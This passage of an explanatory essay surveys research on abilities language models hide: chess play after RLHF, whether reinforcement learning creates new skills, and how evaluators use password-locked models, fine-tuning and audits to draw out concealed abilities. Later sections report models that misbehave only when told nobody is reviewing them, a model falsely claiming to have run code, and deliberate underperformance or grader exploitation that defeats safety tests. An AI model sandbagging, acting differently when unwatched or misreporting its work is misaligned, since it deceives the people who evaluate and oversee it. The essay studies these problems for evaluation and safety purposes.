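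Across the models that West and Potts tested, those with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on tasks that require randomness or originality. A forecaster who follows the benchmarks will see the gains from post-training but not these losses, and may wrongly assume that the newer model is better at everything. It is hard to say how much useful ability is lost. A model that can run a program doesn't need to pick random numbers itself, but originality in writing has no such easy substitute. A writer who wants twenty different plot ideas may well do better with a base model.

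### The chess puzzle

Chess results seemed to show that RLHF could make a model lose an entire skill. Players record a game as a list of moves, so a model can choose the next move by continuing the text, which is what pretraining teaches. In September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on social media that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released, played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. The model easily beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700 and never attempted an illegal move.

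Slatton had earlier tried to build a player of about 1000 Elo with GPT-4, which was a stronger model in most other ways. Descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning did not help, and GPT-4 lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead. The Elo system predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

By this formula, a player rated 1800 should score about 99% against one rated 1000. Slatton had reported that GPT could not play chess at all, but now blamed that failure on RLHF in the chat models.

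The comparison had a serious flaw, because the strong player, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had also been through post-training. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes it as a model tuned to follow instructions. One obvious difference from the chat models was that it continued a text instead of replying in a conversation. The chat models' weaker play could therefore be due to the conversation format as much as to RLHF.

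In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight played 13 models against Stockfish at its easiest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct again did far better than the rest. Base models from other developers did not play well, which is evidence against the idea that large base models generally have this ability and lose it in post-training. According to a summary of the experiment, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, other model families showed no comparable gap between base and chat versions. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that Llama 3.1 70B struggled both with and without instruction tuning.

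One likely reason is the training data. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) cites a December 2023 OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. A model can only have a hidden skill if it has learned that skill, and other developers may not have trained their models on the same material.

About a week after the first post, Dynomight found a way to make GPT-4o, a chat model, play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The prompt included three examples, each with a game so far and a good reply, and told the model to repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. Willison suggests that the repetition helps the model reconstruct the state of the board. Repeating the moves also turns the reply into a game record, a kind of text found in the pretraining data. As with the opening words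 discussed earlier, once the model is some way into a familiar kind of document, it may continue much as it would have before RLHF.

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes an experiment in which the chat version of GPT-3.5, even after fine-tuning for chess, played much better when it received the game as a single block of moves than when the moves alternated between user and assistant. Evaluators who tried only the second format would have underestimated the model despite training it for the task. Illegal moves can also lead to underestimation, because a model that loses a game through one illegal move may have played well until then. They caused many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in tests by the programmer Adam Karvonen.

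GPT-4o improved without any change to its weights, which is strong evidence that much of its chess skill was hidden but weaker evidence that RLHF hid it. To settle that, someone would have to test the same model before and after RLHF with equally good prompts in both formats.

### Whether undoing these losses causes jumps

Preference training did not lower GPT-4's average exam performance, so there was nothing to recover. Models refuse almost every request on some dangerous topics, but their developers trained them to refuse and know what to look for. If someone removes the refusals, the public may be surprised by what the model can do, but a developer that has tested a version without them should not be.

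The losses of calibration and variety are different because they were unintended and ordinary benchmarks can miss them. In forecasting, the loss can be very large under some conditions. But restoring accurate uncertainty would mostly make a model's existing knowledge more reliable, and restoring variety would help with tasks that the usual tests give little weight. Neither is likely to add many months of apparent progress to an index that combines many benchmarks.

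GPT-4o's chess is the closest example to a visible jump. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, about six months before Dynomight's follow-up. Within about a week of Dynomight's first post, the model's apparent skill rose from very poor to nearly 1800 Elo, which would look like a sharp break on a chart of GPT-4o's chess results alone.

Dynomight's prompts brought a newer model back to the level of an older one, so they would not have changed a chart of the best language model at chess. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had reached that level 14 months earlier, and specialised programs had been better than any human for decades. A hidden skill can cause a jump in what AI as a whole appears able to do only if it is missing from every model that observers can test and recovering it takes someone past the best result so far.

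Chess supports the claim that hidden abilities lead to underestimation. Slatton tested GPT-4 with some care and still misjudged what OpenAI's models could do until one with a different format came out. By November 2024, according to Willison, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the last model of that kind that OpenAI still offered. Outsiders can compare versions of Llama because Meta publishes the base models, but when a developer keeps its base model private, they must rely on the developer to make the comparison and report it.

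## What reinforcement learning draws out of a base model

RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can more than double a model's score in mathematics. One explanation is that the base model could already solve the problems, but only once in many attempts, and training made those successes common. If so, judging the base model by single attempts underestimated it, and training closed a capability gap. The other explanation is that there was no such gap because training gave the model a new ability.

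### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually try to separate these explanations with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

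Researchers calculate pass@k for a benchmark by averaging it over the problems. Suppose one model always solves the same 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second model solves every problem 2% of the time. Both score 2% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the first still scores 2% and the second scores 99.4%. Only the second model has occasional successes that training could make more common.

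GRPO, a widely used training method, works on exactly these scattered successes. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Attempt i then gets an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A 2% success rate produces at least one success in about 15% of such groups, but a rate of 0.01% does so in fewer than one group in a thousand.

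A high pass@k can also come from luck. Every answer in the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Luck matters much less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

### Base models against their trained versions

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. The models had up to 128 attempts per problem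 on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME and a similar competition.

The trained models were clearly better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images, although the starting models in those comparisons had already learned to follow instructions.

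Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on a separate benchmark, MATH500. The scores below are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
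| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the single-attempt score nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about five points. More than four-fifths of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, so the gap between single-attempt and many-attempt scores can close quickly once someone has a working training recipe.

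The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. After 150 steps, pass@256 on Omni-MATH was within a point of the base model's. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model, but none of the six added much. The trained models mostly solved problems that could already be solved before training. On the AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those at least once.

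*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) starts instead with the problems that training fixed. A small Qwen model got 29 school-level problems wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and got them right after reinforcement learning. The ability was barely hidden, because before reinforcement learning the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each, and a single sampled attempt succeeded about 24% of the time. Much of the improvement in these experiments came from better answer formatting, although longer training also added a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changed which outputs the model was most likely to produce, but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

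Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. So post-training can add ability to a particular model, but DeepSeek-R1 already had this ability, and anyone who had tested it would have known.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

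The base models' lead after many attempts may be partly due to luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school-level problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 with sound reasoning at least once. On the AIME, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning and looked at the hardest of the rest. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six. These results rule out luck as the main explanation, but six problems are too few to show how much it contributes.

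Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude answers that were correct only by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

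They also explain why a program that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts, correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

In this example, attempts with correct reasoning score on average 0.72 above the mean for all attempts, while those with faulty reasoning score 0.08 below it. Training therefore favours correct reasoning, even though the grading program never reads the reasoning. Half the right answers still come from faulty reasoning, and ordinary pass@k gives them full credit.

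Wen and colleagues' result weakens the claim that everything a trained model can do was already within the base model's reach. Another language model graded the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. Wen and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, but a grader that is too strict about skipped steps could still put a base model at a disadvantage. The explanation about rewards also fits both views, because it requires the base model to produce some correct reasoning for training to reinforce.

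### When the base model never succeeds

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning cannot create an ability. They define a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Ideal RLHF only reweights the original model's responses, so a response with a probability of zero stays impossible.

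Language models almost never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so by this definition nearly every model can already answer nearly every question, including a model that produces random text. The size of the probability matters much more. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Odds of one in a million become about 2%, while odds of one in 10²⁰ remain negligible. Some recipes, including the one Yue and colleagues used for their own training, drop the penalty, which removes this limit.

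The argument also treats every question separately. But a model uses the same weights for all questions, so practice on easier problems may make it more likely to solve a hard one that it never solved during training. NVIDIA's *ProRL* claims that prolonged reinforcement learning produced strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. But the gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and performance then stalled or declined, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

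Another way past the limit is to reward partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared "sparse" rewards, given only for complete success, with "dense" rewards, which give credit for getting closer. One task was to produce a particular film quotation. With sparse rewards, a model that initially succeeded in 3.5% of attempts reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.48% reached only 10%, and one that had not produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts stayed at zero. Dense rewards, based on how many letters would have to change to match the quotation, brought the model that started at 0.48% to nearly 50%.

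A 7-billion-weight Qwen model began with a 3.9% success rate on a single AIME problem. Training on that problem with sparse rewards raised the rate to 10.2%, while training with dense rewards, which gave credit for intermediate steps, raised it to 92.2%. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. But a success rate of 3.9% corresponds to a pass@128 of about 99.4%, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues the model could already solve the problem. When Clay and colleagues first trained a model to avoid the correct answer until it never gave it, even dense rewards left its success rate at zero, although it earned more partial credit. The experiment therefore shows that better rewards can make a rare success common when ordinary rewards fail, but it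 is weaker evidence that they can produce success in a model that never succeeds.

Dense rewards also contain information about the solution. For the AIME problem, the researchers had to identify five useful intermediate results in advance, and a second model checked for them. Identifying such results is easy for one solved problem but much harder for a problem nobody has solved. When researchers can do it, some of the trained model's ability comes from the people who designed the reward.

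### Having the parts but not the whole

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it has every necessary skill but rarely combines them, the obstacle is composition. If it lacks one of the skills, it must acquire that skill first, and rewarding complete solutions is unlikely to help.

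To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 9 followed by 0. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each combined problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights learned the operations separately, by imitation. They could then carry out either one almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each.

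Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the single-attempt success rate of the third model, Google's Gemma, from zero to 48%. The difference is at least partly due to successes Gemma had before reinforcement learning. According to its training logs, it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough to start from.

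A small amount of help changed the outcome for the Qwen models too. After 100 worked examples of combined problems, the larger model succeeded in 6% of single attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so the model could now solve problems that it would previously have failed in all 64 attempts. This is more than Yue and colleagues found in their models. After 300 examples, the same model already succeeded in 75% of single attempts before reinforcement learning, so pass@64 had less room to grow. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success to 99%.

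Testing skills separately can miss a skill that a model has. Some models had learned the addition step only from 300 combined examples. They failed almost every test of that step alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised their success rate from at most 0.5% to between 17% and 40%. An evaluator who relied on the separate tests would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill. Qu therefore does not claim that such tests are better than counting complete solutions. The models and tasks were also very simple, and a real proof or program is much harder to divide into skills.

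### Training before and after imitation

The order of training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning at several points during that training. Reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens raised the model's score on school-level problems from about 2% to 18%, although some early runs brought no improvement.

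When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing in earlier studies comes from the imitation stage, not from reinforcement learning itself.

This probably explains only part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. However, they allowed hundreds of attempts, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, which may be too few for a base model to overtake the trained one. The Qwen base models had also completed a much longer pretraining, which may have included many worked solutions.

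Imitation training on purely mathematical data lowered the model's average score on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, whereas reinforcement learning left the scores almost unchanged. So imitation training may hide or destroy abilities unrelated to the subject it teaches. Mixing other material into the imitation data might reduce the loss.

Direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of math- and reasoning-rich text to pretraining greatly increased the later gain from reinforcement learning, but quadrupling the model's size did not. This fits the view that pretraining largely determines what reinforcement learning can draw out.

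### Forecasting the gain from the base model

Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore estimate much of the improvement before paying for the training. The estimate should be most reliable when a program can check the answers, the base model already succeeds sometimes, and the training problems resemble the test problems.

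A base model's scores give only a wide range for how well it will do after training. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 10.2% on Omni-MATH with one attempt and 69.1% with 256, and the trained model reached 28.3%. A forecaster who looked only at the first number would have guessed too low, and one who expected training to make every occasional success reliable would have guessed about 40 points too high. Models with similar starting rates can also end up with very different results. In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, training with sparse rewards raised one model's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, but raised another's only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the AIME problem. Results from earlier models trained with the same recipe on the same kind of task are probably the best guide to where in the range a new model will score.

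Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails a problem 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, with 95% confidence. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at Qu's test problems, then solved nearly half of the problems after training. Testing it on the 2,000 training problems would have given a faint warning of this improvement. A poor prompt can also make a base model look worse than it is, so Bansal and colleagues gave their model eight worked examples before each question.

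Such tests are feasible. Running 256 attempts at 821 problems takes about 210,000 answers, while 450 training steps with 128 problems each and eight attempts per problem take about 460,000. By running the test, developers can avoid being surprised when training makes rare successes common, and so can outsiders if the base model is public. Surprises are hard for anyone to avoid when the base model shows no success at all and a new reward, a few worked examples or a stronger teacher then enables it to succeed. Tasks whose results no program can check are also hard to forecast, because someone would have to read hundreds of attempts to find the one that worked.

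## How evaluators look for abilities a model does not show

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model might score higher with another prompt. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability need an upper bound, which they cannot establish by testing prompts, however many they try.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt.

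Evaluators can fine-tune the model briefly on a task instead of searching endlessly for the right prompt. If the model could already do the task, its score should rise quickly. If the score stays low, that is evidence that the model can't do the task, but only to the extent that such training reliably reveals existing abilities.

Let w be the model's ordinary score, e its score after elicitation and c the best score any reasonable prompt could achieve. The share of the hidden performance that the method recovers is

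ρ = (e − w) / (c − w)

and therefore

c = w + (e − w) / ρ

Suppose a model scores 20% at first (w) and 60% after fine-tuning (e), and the method is known to recover 80% of hidden ability (ρ). The best possible score (c) is then 70%, and the undetected gap is 10 points. With a real model, evaluators don't know c, so they can't calculate ρ. They have to measure ρ on models whose hidden ability they already know, then assume it is the same for the real model. The correction also fails when the score doesn't change. Either the model has no hidden ability or the method recovered none of it, and in the second case c could be anything. A method that always recovers 80% is therefore much more useful for setting an upper bound than one that usually recovers everything and occasionally nothing.

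### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden ability. They trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. The capable models had about 7 billion weights, and the weak model had 1 billion for most tasks. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining what is wrong with a faulty program.

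Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought the models close to the scores they got with the password in programming, mathematics and MMLU. On tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

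The exception was explaining faults in programs, where fine-tuning on reference explanations left a large gap. But when the researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by the capable model instead, the score came very close to the ceiling. The gap probably arose because the reference explanations were hard for this model to imitate, not because the ability was especially well hidden.

Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model from Meta, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their full ability, and more of these demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had similarly tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Because weak demonstrations can leave abilities hidden, a low score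 on such a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Demonstrations from one part of a task often unlocked the rest. Training on one branch of mathematics restored the model's ability in the others, and training on either mathematics or programming helped with both. This worked even when each part had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked ones were not very effective, so evaluators can't safely assume that every harmless task can replace a dangerous one.

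Without demonstrations, evaluators can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem, which left few successes to reinforce. When the researchers trained a model to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning failed completely. Unlike the base models in the previous section that never succeeded, this model certainly had the ability.

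A password lock is an artificial way to hide an ability, and one added by late fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. To check this, the researchers also trained very small models with the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small. Other differences are harder to test. The researchers had trained the capable models specifically for these tasks, so the hidden skill may have been easier to bring out than one a model picked up incidentally in pretraining.

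### A lock that prompts could not open

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports a more demanding test. The researchers made ordinary password-locked models as well as models with a new lock based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity while it runs.

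On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the new lock. Combining techniques also seemed to help. An evaluator who saw the prompts work on multiple-choice questions would have been wrong to trust them for programming. ρ depends on both the method and the task, so a high value on one task is weak evidence of a high value on another.

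Fine-tuning probably works better than prompting because it can change the weights that implement the lock, while a prompt has to get past it. This fits the small models of Jain and colleagues, in which later training had left an old skill largely intact and further training soon brought it back. Training on a demonstration also corrects the model at every one of a program's hundreds of tokens, whereas a prompt has to guide the model through the whole program without any correction.

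### Telling elicitation from teaching

Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate what a model could already do, because a higher score may mean that the training taught it something new. Whether the ability was already there matters for safety because almost anyone can unlock an existing ability that needs only a few examples, while teaching a new one takes more data and money.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how much information the model absorbs in training. For n training examples, the excess description length is

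EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise of the correct answer to example i, defined as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that answer just before it trains on the example. A probability of one in eight gives a surprise of 3 bits. L is the average surprise on new examples after training. The formula adds up the surprise for all the training examples and subtracts L times the number of those examples. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but the average surprise on new examples will be as high as before training, so the EDL will be about zero.

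An extended version of their example with eight possible rules shows how the measure works. Suppose a model has to give the right code word for each of 100 cities, and there are eight code words. In the first case, the code words follow one of eight rules that the model has already learned, and each rule gives a different word for the first city. The first answer provides 3 bits of information, which is enough to identify the rule, so the model can then predict the other 99 words. In the second case, the code words are assigned at random, so the model must learn each city's word separately, at 3 bits per city.

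| Different cities seen | EDL if the model knows the rules | Cities it gets right | EDL if there is no rule | Cities it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 100 | 0.03 bits | 1 |
| 10 | 3 bits | 100 | 3 bits | 10 |
| 100 | 3 bits | 100 | 300 bits | 100 |

In the second case, the 3 bits after ten cities are the 30 bits of surprise so far minus ten times the 2.7 bits that an average city still produces. The model in this case has learned only a tenth of its task, yet it has absorbed as much information as the model that mastered the task in the first case. EDL per example falls from 3 bits to 0.03 when training only selects a rule the model already knows, and rises from 0.03 to 3 when the model has to learn each city.

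Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in experiments with Llama, Qwen and other models of up to 14 billion weights. After they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence for the measure, because it changed as predicted when the researchers changed what the model knew. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, found that a few bits in a single example could often elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance.

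Evaluators can also limit the information by limiting how many weights can change. An earlier study by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), trained only a few randomly chosen weights. Training between 10 and 100 weights could recover up to half of the difference between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is far too little to store a new subject, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other weights.

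Such a small change may raise scores partly by teaching the model the expected format rather than by recovering an ability. A model can score badly because it doesn't know to write "The answer is" before a number, which it can learn from very few examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring surprise only on the answer itself. Their measure also depends on the training method and so far covers only learning from correct examples, so it can't yet settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. A low EDL after training shows that the model had little left to learn before it could show the ability, but evaluators need suitable examples to calculate it, so they can't do so for an ability they haven't thought to test.

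### Training only part of a model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this idea to audit models. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random share of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour, updating a small share should be enough to bring it out. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they divide the resulting score by the score the model gets when all the trainable weights are updated.

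The method works only when the number of weights that can change is within a middle range. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears.

They first tried it on five small models that misbehaved only when told that nobody was reviewing their answers, for example by agreeing with a user's faulty reasoning. Using ten kinds of prompt-based attack, they could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. After they trained 5% of the weights, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

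They also tested Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, which tends to express apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. They fine-tuned it by training a small set of added weights. Training 5% of these added weights brought out the apparent distress about as strongly as training all of them, but Gemma needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. The 5% figure is not very firm, because in a comparison with two other models the researchers put the share Gemma needed for distress at 15% to 25%.

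A Qwen model with 35 billion weights gave a clearer result. An earlier large-scale search by other researchers had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the model reached 64% of its full score for false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

However, this method detects tendencies more than abilities. Gemma could already write Greek but lacked the habit of using it to reply to English. It is unclear whether the same test could distinguish a model that can write a dangerous program from one that can't. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method gives false alarms or misses something. The auditor also needs to suspect the behaviour and have examples of it, although examples on a related topic worked for seven models that other researchers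 had built.

### When a low score limits the risk

A low score after elicitation is evidence of safety only if the elicitation was at least as good as any the model will meet in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the risk that people will draw out a dangerous ability from the risk that the model will show it unprompted.

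To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators hire testers to stand in for attackers. A hundred skilled contractors working full-time are probably more capable than the lone terrorists they represent, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should too. But this holds only for methods that exist at the time, and the testers can't anticipate all the better prompts, tools and training recipes that the whole research community will later invent. Developers can repeat the tests as methods improve. If the result changes, they can restrict access to a model kept on their own servers, but they can't take back one whose weights they have published.

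For the risk from the model itself, evaluators usually rely on fine-tuning. According to Redwood Research, this works only if any failing that lowers the model's score in the test also shows up during training, and training penalises it enough to remove it.

A shortage of examples can break the first condition. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing, the model may have a problem with one of the test tasks that training never addressed. Good demonstrations of dangerous work are expensive, so evaluators may realistically have only a handful. A shortage can also leave the penalty too weak, although the password experiments suggest that a few good examples can have a large effect.

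Human demonstrations can break the second condition if the model's own methods work better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent trained to work like those experts might do worse than it would with its own methods, and evaluators would mistake the lower score for its limit. The locked models that learned from Llama 7B had the same problem, but in that case the researchers could see how much ability they were missing.

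Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations, but someone or something must still recognise a good answer. If human graders can't tell a brilliant research plan from a plausible one, training won't reward the brilliant one more, and may instead teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. Graders can partly compensate with effort, for example by spending a week checking something the model produced in five minutes. Redwood Research therefore expects the problem to become serious only when models are far better than people, or have particular advantages that people don't think to look for.

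Some abilities may also be impossible to elicit through training. For example, a model might be able to learn from experience during a month-long project, even if nobody could afford to train it on such projects or make that training work. Finally, a model might deliberately underperform. A low score would then be no evidence of safety unless the elicitation had also overcome the deliberate underperformance.

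### How small a gap evaluators can rule out

Even when elicitation is perfect, sampling error limits how small a gap in scores evaluators can detect. Greenblatt and colleagues kept about 770 programming problems for testing. At a score near 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a smaller gap would be hard to see.

In programming and mathematics, evaluators can get close to this minimum if they have good demonstrations. In programming, they can also get close without demonstrations if the model sometimes succeeds and a program can check its work. For multiple-choice questions, they need a few hundred correct examples. When the only demonstrations come from a weaker source, the remaining gap can be large. If nobody can judge the answers either, fine-tuning gives no useful upper bound.

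These estimates come from models with about 7 billion weights, in which researchers had hidden abilities on purpose. Redwood Research points out that the ceiling in such an experiment is always a level someone has already seen, so the experiments can't show how well the same methods would find an ability nobody has observed in any model. The experiments also measure gaps in percentage points on a single test, which don't translate into months of AI progress.

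Evaluators can therefore support a claim that the gap is only a few points on a well-defined programming test, but not that it is similarly small for a leading model's ability to plan research or persuade people. A low score also rules out only abilities that a prompt could have drawn out of the model as it was. It doesn't rule out gains from new tools or much longer training, which can add new abilities. As models surpass the people who write the demonstrations, evaluators will have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which recovered none of the hidden ability when the locked model produced only random text.

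## What prompts, tools and computing time added to finished models

Nobody knows the full capabilities of an ordinary model, but some of what observers missed becomes visible later, when people find ways to get more out of the model without changing its weights. The size of these gains is a lower bound on how much observers missed, and the dates of the gains show how long they missed it.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

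In the best-known example of a prompt improving a finished model, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022) put "Let's think step by step" before each answer from text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they then used a second prompt to get the final answer. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems.

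Part of the gain reflects a weak starting point. With eight solved examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model already scored 33.8% on MultiArith, so the sentence added about 45 points to the best ordinary prompt rather than 61. On StrategyQA, a test of common sense, the apparent gain depended on how the prompt asked for the final answer. The score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. The sentence brought out an ability to work through a problem in steps, and it did little for questions that don't need steps.

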